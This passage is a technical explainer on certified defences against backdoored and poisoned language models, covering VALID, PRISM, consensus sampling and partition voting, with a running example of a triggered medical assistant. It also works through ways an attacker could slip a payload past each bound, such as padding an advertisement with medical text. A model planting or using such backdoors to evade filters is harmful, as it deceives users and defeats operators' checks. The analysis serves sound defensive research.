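To prove the theorem, we bound M(y|x) for a fixed x and y. Whether y passes the test depends only on x and y, so the result is the same on every attempt. If y fails, the system never returns it and M(y|x) is zero. If y passes, then L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), which is the test rewritten without the logarithm. The system returns y on a given attempt only if it has rejected every earlier draw and then draws y, which has a probability of at most L(y|x). There are at most T attempts, so M(y|x) ≤ T × L(y|x), and substituting the test's inequality gives the theorem.

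The right-hand side depends only on G, k and T. It doesn't include the prompt, so this is an all-prompt bound, and it doesn't include L either. The proof assumes nothing about how L was trained or what its weights contain, so the bound holds for a poisoned model and would still hold if someone later fine-tuned L and planted a new backdoor.

### What happens to a triggered answer

Take k = 5.35, the value that best separated medical from off-topic answers in the paper's experiments. Suppose that payload A is a fixed 20-token advertisement, that L produces it with probability near 1 when the trigger is present, and that G gives its tokens an average probability of 0.001. Then G(y) is 10⁻⁶⁰, and the gap is about 199 bits. The allowance is 20 × 5.35 = 107 bits, so the software rejects the advertisement on every attempt and abstains. The attacker can still use the trigger to stop the assistant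 from answering, and the certificate doesn't count an abstention as a failure.

To get a particular text past the test, an attacker has to make it less likely under L. Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the answer "The cow drinks milk". A prompt to repeat those words makes the answer very probable under L and therefore likely to fail the test. A vaguer question, "Which animal drinks milk?", makes it improbable enough to pass. The best attack raises L(y|x) to exactly 2^(kN) × G(y), which is a problem for an attacker who needs the payload to appear reliably.

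The proof requires the software to draw its answers from the same probabilities that the test uses. Suppose L gives each token in a 20-token answer a probability of 0.5, but the software always picks the most likely token and so produces that answer every time. The test then uses a probability of about one in a million for an answer that is certain to appear, and the theorem's bound could be wrong by a factor of about a million. Temperature settings and cut-offs for unlikely tokens cause the same problem unless the operator applies them when computing L(y|x). A backdoor in the weights can't create such a mismatch by itself, because the samples and the probabilities come from the same calculation. However, tampered serving software could create one, as could an outside provider that reports false probabilities.

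Although G doesn't receive the prompt, an attacker could still influence it through the answer. G processes the answer from left to right, so early tokens affect its predictions for later ones. The attacker could get L to begin its answer with odd characters that raise the probability G assigns to the payload. Emde and colleagues think this is unlikely to work, because G has never been trained on the forbidden content and the attacker can't see its weights or scores. If it did work, the theorem would still hold for the whole text, including the odd characters, but G(y) might be larger than anyone had measured.

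### One output, the worst output and the whole set

To rule out payload A, the company needs a bound on p(U|x), but the theorem bounds only the probability of one exact string of tokens. The domain certificate falls between the two, bounding the probability of the most probable single string in U. The table uses the same numbers as before, with T = 1 and every answer 20 tokens long.

| What the bound limits | Value of the bound | What the paper does |
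|---|---|---|
| One exact output y | 2^107 × 10⁻⁶⁰, about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸ | proves it for every prompt |
| The worst single output in U | 2^107 times the largest G(y) in U | checks it on a finite dataset |
| All of U together | 2^107 × G(U), about 1.6 × 10³² × G(U) | calls it intractable |

The factor 2^(kN) in the theorem means that k is in bits. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm used to measure 5.35, and most machine-learning software computes natural logarithms. If 5.35 was in natural units, the factor is e^107, or about 3 × 10⁴⁶, and the bound for the single string weakens from about 10⁻²⁸ to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The bound for the whole set weakens by the same factor.

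In the second row, the paper replaces U with a dataset of off-topic answers and takes the worst answer in it. Anyone with G can instantly compute the certificate for a particular string, so the company could check every advertisement it can think of. But the attacker chooses the real advertisement, which probably won't be among those the company checked.

The third row comes from summing the theorem's bound over every y in U. Emde and colleagues say they don't compute this sum because U grows exponentially with the length of its members and nobody can describe it precisely. Nazeri and colleagues face the same exponential growth even for a single prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 20 tokens. To bring the sum below 10⁻⁹, the company would have to know that G produces unsafe text with a total probability under about 6 × 10⁻⁴².

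For some outputs, even the first row is empty. At k = 5.35, each token multiplies the bound by about 41, so the certificate is below 1 only if G gives the tokens a geometric mean probability of less than about 2.5%. G can easily give fluent medical prose a higher probability than that, so Payload B, the usual answer with a wrong dose, may get no certificate. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that G may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. They describe the method as "shushing" a model and say it probably cannot align one.

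### An advertisement that passes the test

A certificate of 10⁻²⁸ does not rule out the betting advertisement, as a small change to the payload shows. Suppose that, when the trigger is present, L writes an ordinary medical answer and then appends the same 20-token advertisement.

The advertisement exceeds its own allowance by about 92 bits. In the paper's illustration, medical text has a gap of 1 bit per token, so with k = 5.35 each medical token leaves 4.35 bits unused. Twenty-two medical tokens are enough to offset the excess, so the combined answer of 42 tokens passes and the user sees the advertisement.

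The theorem still holds. If L gives each of the 22 medical tokens a probability of 0.1, each exact wording has a probability of about 10⁻²² and a certificate of about 10⁻²¹. But there are around 10²² such wordings, and all of them end with the advertisement, so the payload appears every time.

This trick depends on applying one allowance to the whole text. If an operator also ran the test on each sentence, the fixed advertisement would fail. The attacker could then vary the advertisement. If L chose among 25 equally likely tokens at each position, and G gave each of them a probability of 0.001, every version would pass with no medical text around it. But it is hard to write a readable advertisement with that much freedom at every word, so checking each sentence would still help.

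### A fixed budget for the whole answer

VALID adapts an earlier idea from copyright research, and the original version does bound whole sets. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to limit how often a model reproduces a protected work from its training data. They compare the model p with a "safe" model trained without access to that work. They call p "k-near access-free" if its output distribution stays within k bits of the safe model's on every prompt. In the strictest version, this means that no output is more than 2^k times as likely under p as under the safe model. Summing over any set of outputs E gives

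p(E|x) ≤ 2^k × safe(E|x)

Unlike in VALID, k here is a total for the whole answer. The factor therefore doesn't grow with the answer's length or with the number of outputs in E, and one can use the inequality without listing the members of E.

Suppose an operator ran VALID with a fixed budget of K bits in place of kN. The same proof would give M(U|x) ≤ 2^K × T × G(U) for every prompt. Because G receives no prompt, G(U) is a single number, which the operator could estimate by letting G generate text freely and labelling the results. If none of a million samples were unsafe, the operator could conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that G(U) is at most 3 in a million. With K = 10 and T = 1, the probability of an unsafe answer would then be at most 0.3% on every prompt, including triggered prompts that nobody had tested. With VALID's factor of 10³², getting this bound below 10⁻⁹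 would take about 5 × 10⁴¹ samples.

However, such a system could say very little, because G's probabilities can't add up to more than 1 and the budget lets M multiply each of them by at most 2^K. Questions that need different answers have to share that total. With K = 10 and T = 1, the system could give a correct answer at least half the time to no more than 2,048 questions whose correct answers don't overlap. Setting K = 20 would raise this limit to about 2 million, but the system could reach it only if G spread its probability almost perfectly over the answers people need. A real guide puts most of its probability on other texts and wordings, so the budget would have to be much larger. The per-token allowance avoids this restriction but doesn't give a useful bound on the set.

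### Results on medical questions

The main experiment by Emde and colleagues resembles the running example. L was Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. G had 184 million parameters and the architecture of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They trained G on about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a dataset of biomedical research questions, and then on L's answers to such questions. For off-topic text they used SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions, without its medical categories. They also dropped answers shorter than 10 tokens and ambiguous ones, such as "10 million people every year", which could refer to a disease.

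When k was set so that the test wrongly rejected 10% of medical answers, 95% of the off-topic answers had certificates below 10⁻¹⁰. About 60% of the medical answers did too, because any exact text of moderate length is improbable. We therefore can't tell much about whether the filter is blocking anything from the absolute size of a certificate. It is more informative to compare the certificate with L's own probability of giving the same off-topic answer to its original question. The certificate was smaller by a median of 24 orders of magnitude, and by at least 6 for 99% of the answers.

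At k = 5.35, the test rejected 99% of off-topic answers and only 1% of medical ones. A tighter domain certificate of ε = 10⁻⁵ on the off-topic dataset required rejecting 15% of medical answers. Allowing five attempts roughly halved the false rejections at most settings, while the bound grew only fivefold.

They then measured how useful the filtered model remained. A PubMedQA question counted as correct only if L picked the right label (yes, no or maybe) and the filter accepted the dataset's full-length answer. L alone scored 73.4%. With a certificate of 10⁻⁵ the score was 66.7%, and with 10⁻¹⁰ it was 47.7%. The ε required for their busy service, about 10⁻⁹, is much closer to the second certificate, where the score is over a third lower than L's alone.

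The filter did worse on exam-style medical questions from MMLU, where the score was 37.1% at ε = 1, a certificate that excludes nothing, and 14.1% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. Emde and colleagues attribute this to the exam questions differing in style from G's training text. A company would therefore need a guide trained on text very similar to its users' conversations, and would have to retrain it when those conversations change.

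### Starting from a pretrained guide

A guide trained from scratch on a narrow dataset knows little about language. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, replace it with Llama-3.2-1B, an existing model with a billion parameters, and call the method PRISM. Such a model has already learned about betting sites and tax fraud, so they have to teach it to give off-topic text a low score. They fine-tuned it on 20,000 medical answers and about 20,000 off-topic ones, which came from SQuAD, real ChatGPT conversations and synthetic conversations. They compared four training losses:

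- PRISM-GA (gradient ascent) raises the probability of medical answers and lowers that of off-topic answers, with no limit on how far it can fall.
- PRISM-NPO (negative preference optimization) also lowers the probability of off-topic answers, but the pressure fades once it is well below that in a frozen copy of the original model.
- PRISM-DPO (direct preference optimization) pairs a medical answer with an off-topic one and trains the guide to prefer the medical answer more strongly than the frozen copy does.
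- PRISM-BC (binary classification) turns the guide into a classifier that gives each answer a single score for being medical.

On answers written by Llama-3-8B, the original VALID guide caught 90.5% of off-topic answers and wrongly rejected 9.4% of medical ones. PRISM-GA caught 97.6% and wrongly rejected 3.1%. The differences were larger on the certified PubMedQA test, where the unrestricted model scored 72.5%:

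| Guide model | Score at ε = 10⁻⁵ | Score at ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-NPO | 32.3% | 14.3% |
| PRISM-DPO | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.4% | 72.4% |

VALID's 31.8% is less than half the 66.7% in the original paper, even though Zhang and colleagues used the guide model released by VALID's developers. The most likely reason is their broader off-topic dataset. A domain certificate depends on the worst string in the dataset, so one difficult string can force a stricter k for every answer. An ε of 10⁻⁵ from one dataset may therefore not hold for another, which matters a great deal when an attacker chooses the payload.

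PRISM-BC's excellent score also needs careful interpretation, because PRISM-BC is close to being a filter that checks only the answer. Any such filter gives a perfect certificate, ε = 0, for every string it rejects, whatever the prompt. PRISM-BC's guarantee holds for the off-topic answers in the dataset, but its scores aren't probabilities and needn't add up to 1, so they can't provide a bound like 2^K × G(U) for strings nobody has checked. PRISM-GA's guide still assigns probabilities, but its best threshold on a test set of mathematics questions was 149 bits per token. At that threshold, the factor 2^K in the bound for the whole set would be multiplied by about 10⁴⁵ with every token.

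Two harder tests come closer to what an attacker might do. In one, the off-topic material was arithmetic disguised as a medical story. The VALID guide caught 86% of it and wrongly rejected 17% of real medical answers, while PRISM-BC made no mistakes. In the other, Zhang and colleagues reversed the correct PubMedQA answers and had a model write convincing false explanations, which resemble payload B. They measured how often a guide rates a random false explanation as more suspicious than a random genuine answer, where guessing would give 50%. VALID scored 80%, the untuned Llama guide 84% and PRISM-BC 92%. World knowledge evidently helps, but even 92% is far too low for a company to rule out wrong doses. Someone could also have poisoned a pretrained guide itself.

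### Reference models that read the prompt

VALID's guide model, G, can't be manipulated through the prompt because it never sees it, but it also lacks the context to judge whether a response is appropriate. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns and a terrible one to a question about showering, yet G assigns it the same probability in both cases. Later copyright work has mostly kept Vyas and colleagues' original arrangement, in which the reference model also receives the prompt.

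*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) combines a capable "risky" model with a safe one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, it takes a weighted geometric mean of the two models' predictions, with weights chosen to stay as close as possible to the risky model while keeping divergence from the safe one within a budget, measured in bits. Budget left over from easy tokens carries forward to later ones. If the prompt looks like text the risky model has memorized, the budget starts in deficit, so the first tokens come almost entirely from the safe model. Across six pairs of models, this closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the risky and safe models with little loss of fluency. With a 70-billion-parameter risky model and a 1.8-billion-parameter safe one, generation took only about 1.1 times as long.

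When a backdoor trigger makes the risky model diverge sharply from the safe model, the mixture moves towards the safe model, so the user still gets an answer. The main theorem holds for every prompt, but it limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the log-ratio over the system's outputs, so individual outputs can have much higher log-ratios. Suppose a system returns the 20-token advertisement 10% of the time and otherwise copies the safe model, which gives the advertisement a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. The system's divergence is only about 19.5 bits. A 20-bit limit on Vyas and colleagues' strict measure would keep the advertisement's probability below about 10⁻⁵⁴. The algorithm by He and colleagues also limits the total divergence along each answer, which would make this fixed text far rarer than 10%, but the bound on the average doesn't guarantee that. Vyas and colleagues derive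 a bound on sets of outputs from the average only by assuming that the log-ratio rarely strays far from its mean, and a backdoored model could violate that assumption. For the strict measure, He and colleagues also prove a version of their guarantee.

Checking such a condition in a finished model is much harder than building it into the software. *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) points out that an exact check takes more computation as the number of possible outputs grows. The paper instead estimates the divergence by random sampling, which can again miss rare events. The guarantee also applies to only one prompt at a time. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that near access-free models can still enable verbatim copying, and notes that the definition does not protect against a user who sends many prompts.

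Giving the reference model the prompt gives the attacker in the running example, who controls a web page that the assistant retrieves, another way to attack. Vyas and colleagues discuss a prompt that says "print the following text", followed by the protected work. The safe model will print it, so the inequality allows the main model to print it too. They consider this reasonable for copyright, because pasting a text into a word processor doesn't make the word processor an infringer. But a medical assistant that repeats a betting advertisement from a web page has failed, even if a clean model would have done the same.

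## Bounding outputs by agreement among several models

A guide model protects its operator only if the guide is trustworthy. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed consensus sampling, in which the operator runs several models on the same prompt and assumes that a certain number of them are safe, without needing to know which ones. The method extends the copyright work of Vyas and colleagues to a setting where an attacker may control some of the models completely.

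If two models independently write exactly the same answer, returning it seems reasonable even if one of them is malicious, because the other would have given that answer by itself. Long answers almost never match word for word, but software can instead compare the probabilities that the models assign to an answer. If one model writes an answer and a second model assigns it at least as high a probability as the first did, returning it is about as safe as asking the second model.

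### The algorithm

The operator has k models and chooses two numbers: s, how many of them it assumes are safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. For each prompt, the software does the following:

1. It picks one of the k models at random and draws a complete answer y from it.
2. It computes the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. It returns y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
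4. Otherwise it discards y and starts again. After R failed rounds it abstains.

With three models and s = 2, the ratio is 1 if all three give y the same probability, and the software always returns y. If one model gives y a probability of 0.3 and the other two give it 0, the ratio is 0 and the software never returns y. If two models give it 0.3 and the third gives it 0, the average of the two smallest is 0.15 and the average of all three is 0.2, so the ratio is 0.75 and the software returns y three times out of four.

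### Proof of the risk bound

Kalai and colleagues prove that, for every prompt and every set U of unsafe outputs, the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models on that prompt.

For a given prompt, let m(y) be the average of the probabilities that the k models assign to an output y, and let g(y) be the average of the s smallest of those probabilities. Each round draws y with probability m(y) and then accepts it with probability g(y)/m(y), so a given round produces y with probability g(y). There are at most R rounds, so the system returns y with probability at most R × g(y).

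Now take any s of the k models. Their average probability for y can't be lower than g(y), because g(y) averages the s smallest values. Therefore

P(system returns y) ≤ R × (average of p(y|x) over those s models)

Adding up both sides over every y in U gives

P(system returns something in U) ≤ R × (average of p(U|x) over those s models)

This is true for any choice of s models, including the s that are safest on this prompt, which completes the proof.

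The set U of unsafe outputs appears only in the last step of the proof and nowhere in the software, so nobody has to recognise an unsafe output. Kalai and colleagues have in mind harms that no inspection can reliably find, such as a vulnerability that a model has planted in a program. The same inequality holds for every U at once, so people who disagree about what is unsafe can each apply it to their own definition.

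Suppose the safe models write R drafts, and an attacker can read them and either choose one for the system to return or make it abstain. Kalai and colleagues also prove that controlling all the other models gives an attacker no more influence than this. With R = 4, the attacker has five options, which are the four drafts and abstention.

### One triggered model, then two

In the running example, suppose the company runs its poisoned medical model alongside two others, with k = 3, s = 2 and R = 4. On a prompt that contains the trigger, the poisoned model gives its payload with probability near 1. If the other two models each have a risk of 10⁻⁹ on that prompt, the bound is 4 × 10⁻⁹. Over a year's 315 million requests, that bound comes to about 1.3 unsafe answers, even if every request contained the trigger.

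For payload A, the fixed advertisement, the software draws the advertisement from the poisoned model in about a third of the rounds. The average of all three models' probabilities for it is about 1/3 and the average of the two smallest is at most 10⁻⁹, so the software accepts it at most 3 times in a billion. Hiding the advertisement behind an ordinary medical answer gets it past VALID but doesn't help here, because the clean models rarely write any answer that ends in a betting advertisement, and the bound covers all such answers together.

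The bound also covers payload B, the plausible answer with a wrong dose, even though no filter could recognise it. But clean models make this mistake too. If they get the dose wrong once in 1,000 answers to that question, the bound is 0.4%, far below the near-certainty the attacker wanted but far above 10⁻⁹. On a question that clean models usually get wrong, the bound rules nothing out.

If the same trigger activates two of the three models, the safest two have risks of 10⁻⁹ and 1. Their average is about 0.5, and four times that is about 2, which doesn't limit a probability. The protection does fail if both triggered models give the same advertisement word for word, because each round returns it with probability 1/2 and the user sees it 94% of the time over four rounds. If the two models have different payloads, each gives the other's payload almost no probability, and the system will mostly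 abstain. An attacker therefore needs two models that share both a trigger and a payload.

The company could also set s = 1, which keeps the bound at 4 × 10⁻⁹ even with two triggered models. Every returned answer then needs support from all three models, so a single bad model can block every answer.

Like VALID's proof, this one fails if an outside provider reports false probabilities. Kalai and colleagues note that software can check that a model's next-token probabilities add up to 1, but this wouldn't show that the provider sampled its answer from those probabilities.

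### Backdoors and jailbreaks

Kalai and colleagues say that their method may be more useful against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its safety training. To defeat the bound with a backdoor, an attacker has to plant it in more than k − s of the models. Jailbreaks don't have to be planted, and researchers have found "universal" ones that work on many models regardless of who trained them.

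The argument depends on how small the clean models' risk is, because the bound is a multiple of that risk. In a talk in November 2025, Kalai gave the example of models with a 5% chance of being jailbroken, where multiplying the risk by 10 leaves no useful guarantee. An aligned model should be extremely unlikely to produce a backdoor's payload by accident, so the bound stays low even after the multiplication. This seems right for payload A and for many kinds of malicious code, but less so for payload B.

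The clean models also read the prompt, so a plain instruction on the attacker's web page could sway all three models, whereas the secret trigger would affect only one. The claim also assumes that the other models don't share the backdoor, which depends on where they came from.

### The price in abstentions

A system that always abstains satisfies the risk bound, so the bound is of little use without a limit on abstention. That limit depends on how much the models overlap. The overlap of two models on a prompt is the smaller of their two probabilities for each possible answer, added up over all answers. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never give the same answer.

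Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all answers, which is the chance that any one round succeeds. The system abstains with probability exactly (1 − Z)^R. An attacker can lower Z, but only so far. With three models and s = 2, at least two of the three probabilities for y are no larger than the second smallest, and at least one of those two must come from a clean model. The second smallest is therefore at least the lower of the two clean models' probabilities. Since g(y) is at least half of the second smallest, Z is at least half of the clean models' overlap Δ, and

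P(abstain) ≤ (1 − Δ/2)^R

In general, s replaces the 2, and Δ is the largest overlap of any group of k − s + 1 safe models. The theorem requires more than half of the models to be safe.

With an overlap of 0.2, the limit on the probability of abstaining is 0.9^R, where R is the number of rounds. With four rounds, the system could still abstain up to 66% of the time, and it takes 44 rounds to bring the limit below 1%. The risk bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds, from 4 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.4 × 10⁻⁸.

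If the triggered model's answers don't overlap with the clean models' answers at all, the abstention rate equals that limit. On ordinary prompts, the poisoned model behaves like the others. If each pair of models then overlaps by 0.2, four rounds end in abstention between 24% and 41% of the time, depending on how much all three overlap. So the attacker can still do some damage by making the assistant refuse more often, although the company could notice a jump in refusals.

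The proportional growth in the risk bound is somewhat pessimistic. However many rounds the system runs, its risk is at most 1/Z times the average risk of the s safest models, because more rounds only give it more chances to return something from the same distribution. With Z = 0.1, the factor is at most 10. But Z varies from prompt to prompt and the operator doesn't normally know it, whereas the operator sets R in advance. R matters most in the guarantee on prompts where the models barely overlap.

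Rounds used in retries count toward the total. If each attempt takes four rounds, a user who presses "try again" ten times after an abstention has used 44 rounds, including the first four. The bound also applies to each prompt separately, so risk accumulates over a long conversation.

Kalai and colleagues prove that no acceptance rule can avoid this trade-off, since lowering the abstention rate on a given prompt always increases the worst-case factor by which the rule multiplies the risk. One drawback is that the system will discard an excellent answer if only one model could have written it. They defend discarding such answers with the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that a US standards body adopted as an apparently elegant design and that turned out to contain a backdoor from the National Security Agency.

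### Why long answers overlap less

Two good models can agree completely about the facts and still have almost no overlap, because overlap depends on the exact text. Suppose two clean models differ only in their taste for synonyms. At each choice between two words, one model picks the first word 60% of the time and the other picks it 40% of the time, so the overlap for a single choice is 0.8. If the models make each choice independently, the overlap for a whole answer shrinks as the number of choices grows. The table assumes that the third model is triggered and has no overlap with the other two, which each have a risk of 10⁻⁹.

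| Independent word choices | Overlap | Rounds to get abstention below 1% | Risk bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 0.53 | 15 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 0.044 | about 210 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | over 50 billion | none |

Under these assumptions, the overlap would be too small to be useful for an answer of several pages. Real models do somewhat better, because the choices within an answer depend on one another. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good model which has read half an answer in one style of punctuation will usually continue in that style, whatever it would have chosen itself. If the first choice settled all the later ones, the overlap in the table would stay at 0.8 at any length. But Vyas and colleagues found very little overlap in their experiments, even between models they had trained in the same way.

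Short, constrained answers are much more promising. For a yes-or-no question, overlap means agreement on the answer. Kalai and colleagues also expect substantial overlap for chemical formulas and factual identifications, where the correct answer can be written in essentially one way. The company might ask its three models only for a dose in milligrams and have ordinary software insert the number into a fixed sentence.

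For longer texts, they suggest steering all the models towards one shared "canonical" distribution. For example, large models could write short hints for a small, less capable model that is unlikely to plant anything subtle, and then check its answer. They also describe a setting L that multiplies the acceptance ratio by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1. This reduces abstention but also multiplies the risk bound by 2^L. They argue that an attacker who can't see the clean models may be unable to exploit the looser acceptance rule, but this is an unproven assumption.

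### Tests on images and poisoned language models

In the revised paper's image experiment, which used 30 prompts, the abstention rate fell from 0.37 to 0.00 as R rose from 1 to 4. This shows that abstention can fall quickly when models overlap enough. None of the outputs was unsafe, but with only 30 results, the upper confidence limit on the unsafe rate is still 0.12. The experiment did not test a language model or a planted backdoor.

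In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (July 2026) poisoned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter language model by fine-tuning them on separate data. Both copies learned to end every answer with a joke, but one learned to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling on the two copies abstained on all 64 test requests, even with 64 attempts for each, which makes the combined system useless as an assistant. The theory predicts this abstention when two models have different payloads, since neither would write the other's opening word.

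In another experiment, closer to the running example, Narang and colleagues trained six copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same medical questions, three with harmful advice and three with sound advice. All six also learned to turn short commands into a structured record of what the user wants. The researchers then ran consensus sampling on groups of four copies, with R = 20.

| Harmful models in the group | s | Structured answers returned | Medical answers returned | Harmful medical answers |
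|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 | 326 of 360 | 2 of 80 | 0 |
| 2 of 4 | 1 | 321 of 360 | 1 of 80 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 325 of 360 | 1 of 80 | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 3 | 360 of 360 | 78 of 80 | 1 |

With s = 1, every model in the group has to support an answer. The system still returned about 90% of the structured answers, for which the software restricted all four models to the same format, but it returned hardly any medical advice. When the operator assumed three safe models, the system answered almost everything, and only one of the 80 requests led to harmful advice, compared with 39 out of 80 for the harmful model alone.

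That last result is encouraging, but the theorem explains little of it. The three sound models gave harmful advice in about 4% of their own answers, so with R = 20 the bound is 83%. The sound models probably overlapped well largely because they started from the same base model and learned from the same data, differing only in random seed. A company that combines models from different developers should expect less overlap.

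These models' bad behaviour was always on, with no trigger, so the experiments don't test the case for which Kalai and colleagues recommend the method. In that case, all the models agree on ordinary prompts, and one disagrees with the rest when the trigger appears.

### Agreement at every token

Narang and colleagues propose to avoid abstention by looking for agreement one token at a time. Their minimum rule gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any model gives it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. The system can then avoid a disputed token without discarding the whole answer. On the same medical questions, it answered every request, but 8 to 13 of the 80 answers were harmful, depending on the group.

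Rescaling weakens the guarantee. If the models overlap by 0.9 at each token, rescaling multiplies a token's probability by up to 1/0.9. Over 100 tokens, the combined factor can reach about 38,000, and it keeps growing with length. When a trigger makes one model's predictions differ sharply from the others', the overlap at a token may be close to zero, and the factor then has no useful limit.

A second rule starts from the base model's probabilities and applies only the changes that all the fine-tuned copies agree on. It did better, with 3 or 4 harmful answers out of 80, and it answered every request. But it falls back on the base model whenever the copies disagree. If the backdoor was already in the base model, as it is in the model the company downloaded, the rule could reintroduce it.

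Other defences compare token probabilities without a second untrusted model. Narang and colleagues describe CleanGen, which replaces a suspect model's token with one from a trusted model whenever the suspect model gives it a disproportionately high probability. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) uses only one model, which writes code from both the full request and a version containing only the functional requirements. The more the two predictions diverge, the more the method favours the one from the shorter version, assuming that this version omits the trigger. Such signals may be weaker in agents that work in many steps. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) compared token probabilities in backdoored agents and found that payload tokens stood out only slightly and inconsistently, even when the backdoor worked.

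### Reliable Consensus Sampling

In December 2025, Cui, Fu and colleagues proposed Reliable Consensus Sampling, a version that samples whole answers and never abstains (*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, 2026). It runs the same R rounds but stores the rejected answers. If every round fails, it shortlists the s rejected answers that came closest to acceptance (or all R of them, if R is smaller). For each shortlisted answer, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models assigned to that answer, and it returns the answer with the highest total.

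Their risk bound has an extra term for this final step:

P(unsafe) ≤ R × μ(U) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ(U)

Here μ(U) is the average risk of the safest models and ρ(U) is the chance that the final step returns something unsafe. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* argues that the extra term is negligible because Z is above zero and (1 − Z)^R therefore shrinks exponentially as R grows.

This is correct if Z stays fixed, but Z can be very small. In the last row of the synonym table, Z is about 8.5 × 10⁻¹¹. At that value, (1 − Z)^R is still 0.9999999 after 1,000 rounds, so the extra term is almost equal to ρ(U), and nothing in the proof keeps ρ(U) below 1. Even when Z is 0.1, it takes 197 rounds to bring (1 − Z)^R under 10⁻⁹. The term is negligible only where the original method would almost never have abstained.

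The final step can also favour a backdoor. With three models and s = 2, it picks whichever shortlisted answer has the highest probability under any single model. A clean model spreads its probability over so many wordings that each one gets perhaps 10⁻²², while the triggered model gives its fixed advertisement a probability near 1. The step therefore picks the advertisement whenever it reaches the shortlist. With R = 4 and almost no overlap, this happens if at least three of the four draws come from the triggered model. The user would then see the advertisement about 11% of the time, however low its probability under the clean models. More rounds would make this payload rarer, but the proof does not establish this for payloads in general.

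Experiments by Cui and colleagues suggest that the extra term is large in practice. They built the safe models' distributions from real language models and simulated the unsafe ones by perturbing those distributions. Ordinary consensus sampling abstained in 72% to 83% of runs across scenarios. Since it abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, the new final step must have determined most of the answers.

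They report a fivefold improvement in the "safe rate", the share of runs in which a safe model wrote the final answer. Averaged over their scenarios, it rose from about 13% to 77%. But abstentions count against this rate, and most of the gain comes from answering where the original method would have abstained. The share of runs that ended with an answer from an unsafe model also rose, from about 12% to 23%. Of the answers each method returned, safe models wrote 77% with the new method and roughly 52% with the original. The improvement matters to someone who needs an answer every time, but which model wrote an answer is a poor guide to whether it is safe. Consensus sampling may return a poisoned model's text precisely because the clean models were likely to write it too.

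## Certificates that limit the attacker's data or edits

The bounds in the last two sections limit what a system is likely to output. Guarantees from another line of research limit the attacker instead. They have the form "nobody who poisons at most r training examples, or adds at most d tokens to a prompt, can change the result".

This approach is attractive for payload B, the wrong dose, because a wrong dose is hard to describe in an unsafe set and clean models sometimes produce one too. The company doesn't have to define an unsafe answer, but it does have to investigate its data suppliers to judge how many training examples an attacker could have slipped in. These guarantees also usually have no ε. The attack has no effect if it stays within the limit, but there is no guarantee if it exceeds the limit.

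### Voting across partitions of the training data

The standard method is *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA), from Levine and Feizi (2020). A hash function assigns each training example to one of k partitions based only on the example's content. The developer trains a separate classifier on each partition, with a fixed random seed and example order, so that the same partition always produces the same classifier. Each classifier votes on an input's label, and the label with the most votes wins.

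Adding or removing one example changes only one partition, and therefore at most one vote. The proof makes the worst-case assumption that anyone who controls a single example in a partition can make that partition's classifier produce any output.

Suppose 50 models vote 40 to 10. Each poisoned partition can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After r such changes the count is 40 − r against 10 + r, so the winner stays ahead as long as r is below 15. At 15 the vote is tied at 25 each. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order of the labels, so the certificate is 15 if that order favours the winner and 14 if it doesn't. In general, for vote counts n₁ and n₂,

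certified changes = (n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded down,

where the gap is first reduced by one if a tie would go to the runner-up.

The damage depends on how many partitions the poison reaches. A thousand poisoned examples in one partition do no more damage than one, but a thousand spread at random would reach all 50. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different partition.

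The drawback is that each classifier learns from only a fraction of the data. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted or deleted training images. On CIFAR-10, a harder dataset of small photographs, they certified at least half against nine.

This tradeoff may be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if the most data-efficient training method needs n clean examples to learn a task, no defence with N examples can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. DPA would then be within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its classifiers use that method. Language models need an enormous amount of text to become useful, so N/n would be small for pretraining.

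### Votes on a prompt that contains the trigger

DPA's theorem applies to each input separately and uses only the votes on that input, so it holds for a triggered input even if the operator doesn't know the trigger is there.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) stress in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that the operator does not need clean data either. If models trained on poisoned data vote 40 to 10 on a prompt, then models trained on any dataset within 14 changes of that data would have given the same answer. If the attacker made at most 14 changes, one of those datasets is the clean one, which the operator has never seen.

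However, the company has to count the votes on each prompt as it arrives, because a wide margin on test prompts gives no information about the margin on prompts that contain the trigger.

Suppose the company's 50 models choose among a few listed doses, with ties going to the winner. On a triggered prompt, every clean model picks the right dose and every poisoned one picks the attacker's.

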